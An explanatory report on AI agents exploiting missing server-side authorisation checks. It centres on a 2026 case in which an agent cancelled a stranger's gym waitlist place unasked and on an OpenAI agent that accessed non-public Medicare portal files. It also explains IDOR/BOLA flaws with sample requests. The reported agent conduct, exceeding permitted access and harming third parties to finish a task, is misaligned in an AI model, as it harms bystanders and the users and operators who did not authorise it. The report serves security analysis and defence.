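# AI agents that exploit weak server-side validation in the services they use

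## How a web service decides what a request may do

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a command shell or a program that sends web requests. It uses them to carry out tasks for a person in several steps, like booking a class, moving a delivery or claiming a refund. The agent logs in to a business's website as its user and sends requests to the business's server, the computer that holds the records and changes them. Some servers enforce fewer limits than their web pages display, so an agent can sometimes take an action that neither its user nor the business meant to allow. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports the best-known example, from August 2026, in which an Australian man asked his assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel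 another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. Whether an agent can take an action like this depends on what the server checks before it carries out a request.

### One request, from the page to the database

An invented gym has an online booking system, and members A and B both have accounts. The gym's policy lets members book at most seven days ahead. A full class has a waitlist with room for four people, and the first person on it gets the next place that comes free. The server offers three API operations, which are actions a program can ask the server to perform. createReservation books a place, joinWaitlist adds a member to the waitlist for a full class, and cancelReservation deletes either a booking or a place on the waitlist. The security company Aikido built a very similar system to re-create the Australian case. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit*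 (2026), a news aggregator's summary of that work, mentions both a seven-day window and an operation named cancelReservation.

On Monday 8 June, A opens the booking page. What the browser downloads is partly a document and partly a program: text and layout, plus code that draws a calendar and responds to clicks. The calendar offers dates up to 15 June and greys out everything later. A clicks on the six o'clock spin class on Thursday 11 June. The code in the page then composes a short message and sends it to the server, roughly like this:

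```
POST /api
Cookie: session=k7Q2x9
{"operation": "createReservation", "class": "spin-1800", "date": "2026-06-11"}
```

The line with the cookie identifies A. Browsers and servers communicate through HTTP, a protocol that treats each request as independent of all the others, as CS 161's *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter of a university textbook on computer security, explains. HTTP alone would give the server no way to connect this click with the password that A typed two minutes earlier. So at login the server opens a session, a record that it keeps on its disk or in its database, and sends the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that points to that record. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to the same server, and the server uses it to fetch the right session before doing anything else, as Stanford's *Sessions and Cookies* explains. Phone apps and other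 programs often send a token instead, a string of characters that serves the same purpose.

The server uses the session to identify the requester as member A. It then runs the createReservation function, which looks up the class in the database, counts the free places and adds a row with A's name. The server sends a reply, and the page displays a green tick.

A booking is a row in the service's database. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, advises people who test agents to check whether a reservation exists in the database, rather than rely on the agent's announcement that it has booked a flight. Likewise, once a cancellation removes the row, the customer has lost the booking, whatever anybody's screen shows.

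### Who is asking, and what they may do

A valid cookie establishes who is making a request, which is *authentication*. Deciding whether that requester may perform a particular action on a particular object is *authorisation*, and it needs separate code. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance for developers, points out that a logged-in user often has no right to do everything that the system makes technically possible. Its example is a bank whose web address for a list of transactions ends in an account number, 901. If a customer changes the number to 523, authentication does not stop the request, because the customer has logged in properly. OWASP also asks whether a failed request was refused by a check or failed only because account 523 does not exist.

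The gym has the same problem. Suppose the Thursday class is full, B's place on the waitlist is record 5207, and A's is record 5209. A request to cancel 5209 and a request to cancel 5207 carry the same cookie and differ by one digit. The server can treat them differently only if its code checks whether the record belongs to the member in the session.

The seven-day window is a different kind of limit because it doesn't depend on ownership. No member may book a date in September yet. This is a *business rule*, a limit set by the service's policy, and to enforce it the server has to compare the requested date with today's. Checking the format is not enough. MDN's *Input validation*, part of a standard reference for web developers, separates syntactic validation (is this a date?) from semantic validation (is it within the allowed bounds?), and "2026-09-10" passes the first but fails the second.

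A *client-side check* runs only in the web page or app. HTML, the language of web pages, has such checks built in. A developer can set a minimum and maximum for a form field, and if the customer enters a value outside that range, the browser shows an error and does not submit the form. MDN recommends client-side checks because the customer learns of the mistake at once, but it also tells developers to repeat them on the server.

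A client-side check is part of the page, and a program that writes its own request never runs the page. The server receives a few lines of text containing a cookie, an operation and a date, and those lines look the same whether a person clicked on a calendar or a program wrote them. If a program replaces the June date with a September date that the calendar has greyed out, the greying has no effect, because it exists only on the user's screen. *Server-side validation*, meaning the checks that the server makes on every request whatever program sent it, is the only kind that can restrict a caller who doesn't use the page. OWASP likewise recommends that the server verify permissions on every request, whatever its source, and that a client-side check never be the deciding one.

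A service can lack a server-side check for a long time without anybody noticing. Members who book through the page never send a September date, so the records look normal and nobody complains. Human judgement also made up for some missing checks. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that much real-world authorisation was never written into software, but was left to the discretion of whoever stood between a request and the system. A receptionist who takes cancellations by telephone does not remove B from the list because A wants the spot, even if no written rule forbids it.

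### Agents, harnesses and a user's login

A language model on its own only produces text, so to book a class it needs a *harness*, the software that runs the model as an agent. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model may respond with a call to one of them, for example to open the booking page. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop itself and "scaffolding" for the prompt and tool descriptions, while Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably.

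OpenClaw is one such harness, and Bonk reported in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) that it was the one used in the Australian case. It is free, open-source software that people run on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot until the end of January 2026, and a non-profit foundation now looks after it. OpenClaw has no model of its own. Its documentation lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the possible suppliers, along with models that run on the user's own machine, so knowing that an OpenClaw agent took an action does not identify the model that chose it. The same page lists filling in forms and repeating web tasks as everyday uses.

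*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the route an instruction takes. The user writes a message in a chat app such as Telegram or Slack. A central program, the gateway, receives it and passes it to the agent runtime, which adds the earlier conversation and any stored instructions and sends everything to the model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime either handles it directly, as with reading a file or fetching a web page, or forwards it to a process on the user's machine that can run shell commands. Unless the user has set up a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), those commands run with full access to the machine's files. An agent of this kind can therefore do more than click on a page, though this does not explain how it gets from the page to the server's operations.

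To act for A at the gym, the agent also needs A's login. OpenClaw's *Browser login* recommends that the user sign in by hand, in a browser profile reserved for the agent. The user can also give the agent a password to type into the form, or let it use the everyday browser profile with its existing logins. In all three cases, the agent's browser holds A's cookie, which the server uses to look up A's session. A password, cookie, key or token that lets an agent act as its user, or for its user, is a *delegated credential*. With an ordinary session cookie, the server cannot reliably tell A from A's agent.

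Some developers think this is how it should be. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post about agents that businesses build into their own products, proposes that a business treat the agent as the user, with the same rights, and send each of its actions through the API, where the business rules and validation apply. If a customer under eighteen tries to buy alcohol, the check on adding to the cart should stop the sale, and the business should not rely on the model to do it. The post argues that the agent can then do no damage that the user could not do alone. A commenter replied that the agent can still do damage that the user could do alone but would not.

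Both are right, and the gym example shows the difference between what a user could do and what most users would do. If the server never checks whether a place belongs to the member cancelling it, A could have cancelled B's place at any time since the system went live. Most members would not know how to write the request, and most probably would not want to. The post's argument also assumes that the API enforces the rules. If it doesn't, an agent with exactly A's rights can also cancel B's place on the waitlist.

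### Which incidents belong together

The incidents that concern a service with weak checks and an agent on an errand have four conditions in common:

1. The agent holds valid credentials, which its user gave it.
2. The task is ordinary.
3. No attacker and no planted instruction steers the agent.
4. The server accepts an action outside what the user asked for or what the service operator meant to allow. (The service operator is the business that runs the website or API, or its software supplier.)

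The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government agency that advises Australians on cyber security, gave a similar account of the gym case in its notice. It wrote that the agent had achieved the requested task in an unintended way, without the user's explicit approval, and it listed "poorly enforced boundaries" among the factors that make unexpected actions more likely.

The "or" in the last condition matters. If A asks for a spin class in September and the agent books one, the agent has done what A asked and broken only the gym's policy. If A asks to get into Thursday's class and the agent deletes B's place, it has done something that A didn't ask for and the gym didn't intend, and it harms B, who had no part in the request.

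Some cases are unclear. "Get me into the class" is an ordinary task, but it is arguable whether "Get me in, I don't care how" is one too. It can also be hard to establish what the operator meant to allow. If the seven-day limit appears only as a greyed-out calendar, the calendar is the only record of the rule, and somebody might honestly take it for a layout choice. The operator's intent is much clearer for B's place, since it is hard to imagine a gym that wants its members to cancel one another's bookings.

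Excluding attackers leaves out some well-known failures that look similar from the server's side. Stack Overflow describes how attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts. A check that should have confirmed who owned each account never ran. That kind of missing check is familiar, but here people set out to steal the accounts, and the agent worked for Meta rather than for a customer.

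Existing security advice fits these incidents poorly because they involve no attacker. OWASP says that honest mistakes can bypass authorisation, but that fully realising the threat typically takes malicious intent. MDN advises developers to treat a value that the page's form could not have produced as a strong sign of a deliberate attack. Both assumptions were sensible when hardly anyone wrote requests by hand without an ulterior motive. Now such a value, for example a September date, may come from an AI assistant that a paying member has asked to book a class.

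In prompt injection, an outsider hides text in a web page, email or file, and the model follows it as though the user had written it, whereas A's agent receives instructions only from A. Deliberate hacking begins with a person who wants to get past a control, but A only wanted to attend a spin class on Thursday. In a software malfunction, the program fails to do what its code was written to do, but the gym's server carries out the cancellation exactly as its code specifies, and the fault is that nobody wrote a rule to prevent it.

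## The recorded incidents

ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported the gym case on 10 August 2026 under a headline calling it the first known Australian autonomous cyber attack. The article, by Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins, gave only the user's first name. He is Andrew Bird, head of AI at Affinda, an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses, and he had written a blog post about the episode some months earlier. Later coverage draws on these two accounts, and Bird is the source for both.

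### The gym case in order

Bird wanted a place in a class at his gym that tended to fill up fast. He writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he was tired of refreshing the booking page and thought an agent could do it for him. (Mythos is a more capable Claude model that Anthropic announced the week he wrote the post.) SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, says the agent ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and that he exchanged messages with it over WhatsApp. He had used the same set-up to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants.

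Within minutes the agent reported that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed, although Bird had not asked about the booking window. The gym's software supplier ran a GraphQL API that did not enforce this limit.

Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent wrote that the API had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations", that it had tested this on the person in first place, and that the cancellation had gone through. This moved Bird up to third, though he had not asked the agent to remove anybody.

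Bird told the agent to put the person back. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest version of the 8.48pm reply, in which the agent said it could not. The server checked authorisation on createReservation and joinWaitlist, and returned "403 Forbidden", the standard code for a refused request, when either was used for another member. Only cancelReservation lacked the check. The reply's wording implies that the agent had sent at least one request in another member's name, perhaps while trying to restore the lost place. The person would have to rejoin the waitlist at the back. The agent passed on that person's user ID, but nobody seems to have told the person what had happened. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that the agent apologised and promised to leave other members' spots alone.

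Bird then asked the agent to email the software supplier, and he stresses in his post that he had to ask. The draft described the flaw, suggested fixes and compared the operations that enforced authorisation with those that did not. The agent sent him the draft on WhatsApp and waited for his approval ("Yeah, send it"), which it had not done before the cancellation.

### What the evidence consists of

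The main evidence is the chat between Bird and his agent. ABC News published parts of it, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reproduces a screenshot. The chat records only what the agent told Bird, so it does not confirm what the server did. Anthropic's advice to check the database rather than the agent's announcement applies here, because a language model can report an action that never took place. Bird could have checked the waitlist in his gym's app to see whether he had moved up, but he does not mention doing so in his post.

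The software supplier has the server's records, but it told ABC News that it does not discuss specific security matters. Most companies would say that whether or not the story was true, so I would not read it as a confirmation or a denial. ABC News named neither the supplier nor the gym, which makes it hard for anyone else to ask them. Anthropic did not respond to ABC News's request for comment.

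Other sources also provide little independent confirmation. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice of 11 August repeats ABC News's reporting and adds no new findings. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists only Bird's post and the ABC article.

Many readers distrusted the story because Bird's employer sells AI products. Information Age quotes the most upvoted comment in a Reddit thread, whose writer took all of Bird's claims about AI "with a huge grain of salt". Bonk similarly suspected that stories about overreaching agents serve to advertise how capable the technology is. The post does have a commercial side, since Bird argues in it that businesses should give agents generous permissions and accept the risk. But his later conduct does not quite fit a publicity stunt. When the story reached the international press,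 he told the BBC that he was unavailable for an interview, and he deleted the post without explaining why. He may have done so because he had made the story up, or because his employer or lawyer had told him to stop talking.

Copies of the post survive. Some readers on an internet forum suspected that a language model had written it, and one cited a result from Pangram, a program that tries to detect machine-written text. If they are right, the post's exact wording deserves less weight, but its account of events could still be true, since someone who builds agents for a living may well let one draft his blog.

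The post is also milder than the ABC report. Bird wrote that the bot "could" cancel other members' reservations, not that it had done so. He left out the waitlist question, the person in first place and the failed attempt to undo the cancellation. The evidence that a stranger was harmed, which is the most serious part of the case, therefore depends on what Bird told and showed ABC News in August. Both the post and the chat that ABC News published months later indicate that some operations enforced authorisation and others did not, though the chat gives more detail. Bird is the source of both, but he evidently did not invent this point for the broadcaster, since he had already mentioned it in the post.

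Aikido later got similar behaviour from Claude Opus 4.6 in its imitation booking system, which makes the story plausible. The episode probably happened much as Bird described it, but no one else has publicly verified the cancellation.

### Disagreements over order, distance and date

News reports differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked about the waitlist. The Next Web puts the cancellation first and calls it unprompted, and Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* says the agent replied that it had "already" cancelled the reservation during its testing. Axios, Tom's Hardware, Information Age and SigmaLive all put the question first. The Australian Signals Directorate seems to have read the ABC report the same way, because it describes the removal as a way to achieve what the user had requested.

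The passage behind the disagreement doesn't make clear when the agent removed the other gym-goer. Schneier (2026) quotes it in *AI Genie in the Wild*: Andrew asks whether he can move up, and the agent "came back" and told him that it "had kicked another gym-goer off the list". The removal could have happened before he asked or between his question and the agent's answer. The word "already" in the agent's own message fits both readings. That message begins with a flaw in the API and ends with Andrew's new position, so it reads more naturally as an answer to his question, but this doesn't settle the order. The times on the surrounding messages probably would.

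How much of the outcome Bird asked for depends on whether Bird's question came before the cancellation. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued on X that talk of an agent running loose is misleading, because Bird asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. If the question came first, Roth has a point, although asking whether something is possible is not quite an instruction to do it. If the cancellation came first, the agent removed a stranger when Bird had only asked it to book classes, and Roth's objection doesn't apply.

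The sources also differ on how far ahead the agent could book, though this matters less. Bird's post, Axios and SigmaLive use "months", while Men's Fitness and PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* use "weeks". The confusion appears to come from the ABC article. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that it uses "months" in one place and "several weeks" a few paragraphs later. Nine or ten weeks would fit both descriptions, and all of these figures are beyond the gym's booking window.

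It is also unclear whether the agent made any of these early bookings. PBS and Axios report that it did. In his post, Bird claims only that it could, and Tom's Hardware reports that it offered him the option. This discrepancy matters more than the one between weeks and months, because finding an unenforced limit and telling the user about it is quite different from exploiting it.

The AI Incident Database dates the episode to 30 April 2026, while the BBC report gives only April. Bird wrote his post in the week of the Mythos announcement, which Anthropic made in early April, and he described the bot as something he had built recently. If he did write the post that week, the episode cannot have happened on 30 April, and early April or shortly before is a better estimate.

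The early booking fits the four conditions more clearly than the cancellation does. Bird had given the agent permission to act for him, the task was ordinary, no outsider steered the agent, and the server accepted dates that the gym's policy ruled out (assuming the agent tried one). The cancellation meets the same conditions, except that on Roth's reading the task was no longer ordinary by then.

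### The Medicare statistics portal

A second Australian case is much better confirmed but fits the conditions less well. Services Australia, a government agency, runs a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from that website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

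The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the agent was looking for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

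OpenAI described the method in an email to Services Australia. Anyone can request reports through the portal, and the model had discovered that the server would also execute instructions sent that way. The model needed no "private account or password". It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or kept a way to regain access.

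That last assurance is in some doubt, because the iTnews headline *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* conflicts with what OpenAI's email says about credentials. The discrepancy matters for judging how serious the breach was, but not for explaining how the agent got in, which OpenAI says required no login.

Some security specialists doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on a review of archived copies of the website, which found that the site's own code directed the statistics service to an unauthenticated endpoint, a server address that responds without checking who sent the request. On that evidence, the agent may only have followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it unclear whether this was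 a hack in the normal sense. By contrast, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had said that the agent found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. At that point, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

The review came out before the text of OpenAI's email became public, and the email somewhat changes the likely explanation. An open endpoint would explain how the agent reached the service without a password, but not by itself how a request for statistics led to a list of internal files and a new file on the server. For that, the server also had to accept instructions that a reporting form should never pass on. The two accounts are compatible, since the site may have pointed callers to an open address and the program at that address may have validated too little of what they sent.

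Services Australia learned of the incident from OpenAI, whose security team had documented it by 12 August after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September at an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. The agency's security staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese complained about the delay and promised that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach.

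Both the AI developer and the server's operator have confirmed the central facts of this incident, whereas nobody has confirmed those of the gym case. But the agent held no credentials from a user, so the incident does not meet the first condition. It meets the second only in part, because looking up public spending figures is an ordinary task, but this one came from OpenAI's own training and evaluation work rather than from a customer. No attacker steered the agent, and the server accepted an action that its operator had not meant to allow.

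### Other candidates from 2026

TechRadar lists more contacts with Australian government services that OpenAI found in its review. In one, agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and retrieved configuration information and aggregate survey statistics. No user had given the agents this credential. The server may have checked the key correctly, in which case the mistake was leaving it exposed.

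Another agent, researching wildfire statistics, used the Fire History service of the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service. It sent specially composed queries and inferred from the answers some metadata (information about how the database was organised) that the service did not intend to publish. As in the Medicare case, but on a smaller scale, an agent doing research used a public service whose server returned more than it should have. OpenAI also disclosed that an agent had accessed a public crime-mapping tool in the same state. Accessing a public tool is not in itself a breach, and the company's brief description does not establish which limit, if any, the agent crossed.

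The theft of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant fits the conditions least well. Thieves directed the agent, which acted with Meta's authority rather than through a user's login, and the weak check was in the service's own agent. The flaw still resembles the gym's, because both systems changed a record without checking that the requester had rights over it.

Suppose instead that an honest customer asks her own agent to recover an old account, and the agent picks one belonging to somebody with a similar name. If Meta's assistant then attached her email address to that account, the incident would meet all four conditions. No such case has come to light, but it would require only the weakness that the attackers used.

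Several AI companies also disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The Next Web mentions OpenAI models that escaped containment and reached the open web, and Anthropic models that compromised three real organisations. Information Age also reports that a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access. Much of the press compared the gym case to these disclosures, and The Next Web called it the same failure on a smaller scale. In all of these cases, an agent went further than anyone intended. But the gym agent was using a customer's login to run an everyday errand, while the other models were doing tasks set by the companies testing them.

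This section excludes cases in which agents deleted their own users' data, such as the loss of a company's production database. If the user's credential allows deletion, the server has good reason to accept the request, and the problem is how much the credential permitted.

The table applies the four conditions to the cases with enough detail to judge.

| Case | Login given by the user | Ordinary task | No attacker | Server accepted an unintended action |
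|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, booking beyond the window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent made such a booking |
| Gym, stranger's place cancelled | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes, by Bird's account |
| Medicare statistics portal | No login used | Yes, but set by OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Victorian health reporting system | No, an exposed key | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| New South Wales Fire History | No sign of one | Yes, but set by OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
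| Meta account recovery | No, Meta's own agent | No, account theft | No | Yes |

### How many cases there are

By the start of December 2026, the gym case appears to be the only publicly reported incident that meets all four conditions. It depends on one man's account, which neither the service operator nor any other independent party has confirmed. The AI Incident Database lets readers file similar events as "variants" of an existing entry, but the entry for the gym case, Incident 1642, has none. The incidents its software lists as textually similar are an automatic dismissal from 2014, Amazon's biased hiring tool and a defamation case about autocomplete.

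The gym story is a single unverified case, so it cannot support the much broader lesson Schneier drew from it, that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything. There may be other evidence for that claim.

However, a low count is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because they are hard to notice. The gym's server received a valid request from a logged-in member and carried it out, so the operator may have seen nothing wrong. The person who lost the place had no way of knowing why. Bird knew only because his agent told him, and the public learned of it because he works in AI and wrote about it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach about two months later, by searching its own records of agent runs. A person with an assistant on a home computer is unlikely to do such a search.

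The number of people using agents also limits the number of incidents. According to a WIRED article cited by The Next Web, most people have never used an agent, and mishaps attract far more attention than adoption does. If that is right, a single reported case by the end of 2026 may reflect how few people had given an agent their logins, and it can't be used to estimate how often an agent with a login does something like this.

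## What the server fails to check

Developers write authorisation checks separately for each operation, and they can leave out several kinds. In the examples below, member A of the invented gym sends every request on Monday 8 June with the same valid cookie, so only the request bodies appear.

### Five requests with a valid cookie

A first tries to book a class in September, well outside the seven-day window:

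```
{"operation": "createReservation", "class": "spin-1800", "date": "2026-09-10"}
```

If only the page's calendar compares this date with today's, the server adds the booking. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of software flaw, includes CWE-602, "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security", which describes a server that relies on the client for a mechanism meant to protect the server. A booking window protects the gym's policy more than its server, so the fit is slightly loose, but the mistake is the same. OWASP's (2023) list of the ten main API security risks has no closer match. Its sixth entry, API6, covers automated overuse of a business process, such as a program that buys up all the tickets to a concert, and one early booking does not really amount to overuse.

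A can also name a record that belongs to somebody else. Record 5207 is B's place on the waitlist:

```
{"operation": "cancelReservation", "reservation": 5207}
```

If the server doesn't check that a reservation belongs to the user making the request, it can delete another user's reservation. This is an *object-level authorisation failure*. MITRE's *CWE-639* calls it "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", where the "key" is the record number that the caller supplies. OWASP's list puts it first, as API1, Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA). Many developers still use an older name, insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a guide for programmers, treats the two terms as interchangeable. NetrunSecurity's *OWASP API* reproduces an example in which a request deletes a document by its ID and the server makes no further permission check, so one user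 may be able to delete another's document. The gym agent described the same flaw, with a reservation in place of the document.

Suppose next that the front desk has an operation for giving someone a place out of turn. The members' page has no button for it, but A sends the request anyway:

```
{"operation": "promoteFromWaitlist", "reservation": 5209}
```

Record 5209 is A's own, so an ownership check would let this request through. The server has to check A's role instead, and refuse because A is not staff. OWASP calls the omission Broken Function Level Authorization (API5). *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 joint warning from Australia's ACSC and the United States' CISA and NSA, calls a failure "horizontal" when a user reaches the data of someone with equal rights, as in cancelling B's place. It calls a failure "vertical" when a user gains the powers of someone with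 greater rights, as in using the front desk's operation.

A may also have every right to change a record, but not every part of it:

```
{"operation": "updateReservation", "reservation": 5209,
 "reminder": "sms", "waitlistPosition": 1}
```

The page uses updateReservation to let members choose a text or email reminder. In the database, the reminder setting and the waitlist position are two columns of the same row. Many programming frameworks can copy every field of a request into the matching column with one line of code. If the server does this, it changes A's reminder and also puts A first on the waitlist. To prevent this, the server needs a list of the fields that a member may write. OWASP calls this failure Broken Object Property Level Authorization (API3), and programmers often call this form of it "mass assignment".

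The last request is legitimate at one moment and illegitimate at another. When a place comes free, the gym offers it to the first person on the waitlist, whose page then displays a button to confirm. Nobody has offered A anything, but A sends the confirmation:

```
{"operation": "confirmPlace", "reservation": 5209}
```

The server should check that record 5209 has the status "offered". A developer who assumes that nobody can reach this step without an offer may leave out the check, which lets A into a full class. MITRE gives a similar example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change an address. The official client sends the second only after the first succeeds. The server relies on that order, so a caller who skips the login can change any user's address.

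An ownership check would stop only the request that names B's record, because the other four concern A's own bookings. Two of those four would still harm other members. When A moves to the front of the waitlist, everyone who was ahead of A moves back, even though the server changes only A's record.

### Two flaws in the gym's API, and an asymmetry

Bird's agent reported two flaws, one in enforcing a business rule and one in checking ownership. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that Aikido built both into its imitation of the gym's system. Bird and the AI Incident Database call both real flaws "authorization flaws", but the software supplier would have to fix them separately. A member could still book months ahead if the supplier only added an ownership check to every operation, or delete a stranger's place if it only enforced the booking window.

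By the agent's account, createReservation returned a 403 error when the agent tried to act for another member, yet the agent could book dates outside the window, presumably through the same operation. A developer had evidently considered who was booking but had either overlooked the dates or left the calendar to restrict them. So it makes little sense to call an operation simply "protected", because it can have one necessary check and lack another.

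It is less clear why cancelReservation lacked the ownership check that createReservation and joinWaitlist had. The Next Web suggests that the developer thought hard about who may take a place but never considered who might lose one. That is plausible, since a gym loses money when people book on other members' accounts and probably gets few complaints about members cancelling for one another.

The form of the requests may also partly explain why a server checks bookings but not cancellations. To book a class for another member, a caller presumably has to name that member in the request, and the server can immediately compare that name with the session. A cancellation may contain only a record number, as in the invented gym's API. The server then has to fetch the record and compare its owner with the session before deleting anything. A function that simply deletes the record with the given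 number is shorter, and it passes every test in which members cancel their own bookings. OWASP's *API1:2023 Broken Object Level Authorization* (2023) gives a similar reason why the flaw is common: servers usually do not keep full track of what the client is doing, and rely on the identifiers it sends to decide which object to use.

A third possibility is that staff use the same operation. Receptionists have to cancel bookings for members who telephone, and a check that only lets people cancel their own bookings would block them. The developer would need a rule that allows either the owner or an employee, and may have put off writing it. The supplier has not discussed the flaw, so there is no way to tell which explanation is correct, and more than one may be.

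The agent could not undo the cancellation because the server applied the check to joinWaitlist but not to cancellations, and it was right to refuse a joinWaitlist request in the stranger's name. If all three operations had lacked the check, the agent could at least have put the person back on the list, though probably at the end. The server would have refused the cancellation itself if it had applied the check to all three.

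A 403 response shows only that a server refused a request. The agent said the server refused because the request named another user, which is a reasonable interpretation.

### Why a long identifier does not protect anyone

In the invented gym, A can guess that 5207 or 5208 is somebody else's record. The real system's identifiers were much harder to guess. The one that the agent passed on to Bird, which The Next Web prints in full, is "usr_" followed by 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. If the system chose those characters at random, a program trying a billion identifiers every second would need roughly 10²² years to try all 16³² (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possibilities.

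The agent already had the identifier, so it did not have to guess. The reports do not explain how the agent got it, but a server that sends a waitlist to a member's browser may well include an identifier for each person on the list. OWASP notes that object identifiers can be consecutive numbers, long random strings or ordinary text, and that callers can easily spot any of these types in a request. Some identifiers are public. *OWASP API Security Top 10* gives the example of a car manufacturer's API that accepts a vehicle's identification number, which anyone can read through the windscreen on many cars.

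Long random identifiers stop a thief from counting upwards through every record in a database, which is how some large leaks have happened. ACSC, CISA and NSA therefore recommend them, but add that developers should not use them as a security capability. EC-Council's *What Is an Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)?* points out that one leaked list of user IDs is enough to defeat them if the application has no access control. OWASP, quoted in a CodePath course for programmers, advises treating complex identifiers as an additional layer and keeping the access check. Random identifiers hinder someone who wants everybody's records, but Bird's agent needed the identifier of only one person, on a list that its user had already joined.

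### Why the gaps persist

Developers can build authentication once, at the entrance to a service, and apply it to every request, but authorisation depends on what each operation does. A booking system with forty operations, each needing decisions about ownership, role, permitted fields, state and policy, involves two hundred decisions, and one mistake leaves a gap. *OWASP API Security Top 10* calls the strain of writing such checks across dozens or hundreds of endpoints "authorization fatigue", and attributes a disproportionate number of vulnerabilities to it. MITRE warns that programmers who do not manage these decisions centrally may omit a check in a single code path. ACSC, CISA and NSA explain that no simple library or security function fixes the problem, because each use case is unique.

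Testing misses many of these gaps too. A scanner that sends cancelReservation and receives a success message cannot detect that the cancellation should have been refused, unless someone has given it data on which member owns which record. The agencies warn that some scanning tools cannot detect IDOR at all and that others need special configuration and custom rules. MITRE considers human analysis potentially more effective than strictly automated techniques for finding weaknesses in design and business rules. A seven-day booking window is one example, because the gym's management sets the limit and a generic tool has no built-in rule to test it.

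The server may also offer more operations than the page uses. One API often serves a website, a phone app and staff tools, each of which needs only some of its operations. GraphQL, which Bird's gym used, encourages this because a GraphQL server typically offers all its operations at one address and lets each client pick what it needs. Pages also account for a shrinking share of what servers handle. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* reports that API calls make up 54% of the requests at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. A developer who tests a service by clicking through its pages never tries the operations that those pages don't use.

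In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe a review of a large organisation's AI assistant by the German firm Security Research Labs. They found the address of the back end in the page's code and sent it a malformed request. Because somebody had left a debugging mode on, the reply listed every route the server offered, including undocumented internal ones. It also contained an administrator's password. The researchers stress that none of the flaws was new, and they attribute them to haste, since companies now set up such services in days or weeks while management concentrates on the AI model.

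Many businesses rent their software, so one missing check can affect all of a supplier's customers. Bird described the company behind his gym's system as a "major software provider", in which case other gyms probably had the same flaw. ACSC, CISA and NSA describe a similar case from 2021, in which several phone-surveillance apps sent their data to the same servers and a single IDOR flaw there exposed messages, call records and locations from hundreds of thousands of devices. A gym would struggle to discover that its booking rule isn't enforced, because it can't read its supplier's code or freely test the service. The agencies caution that a customer's tests may interfere with the provider's operations, and they recommend getting legal advice first.

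Applications written by a language model can have the same problem in a more extreme form. Some app-building tools let a person describe a booking system in ordinary language, then generate a page that communicates directly with a hosted database, with no separate server program in between. The database's own access rules are then the only check on what users can do. Such a rule might, for example, let members delete only rows that contain their own ID. If the tool does not generate these rules, the app still looks finished. Its maker can log in, make a booking and cancel it without noticing anything wrong, because a test with one user cannot reveal that users have access to one another's records.

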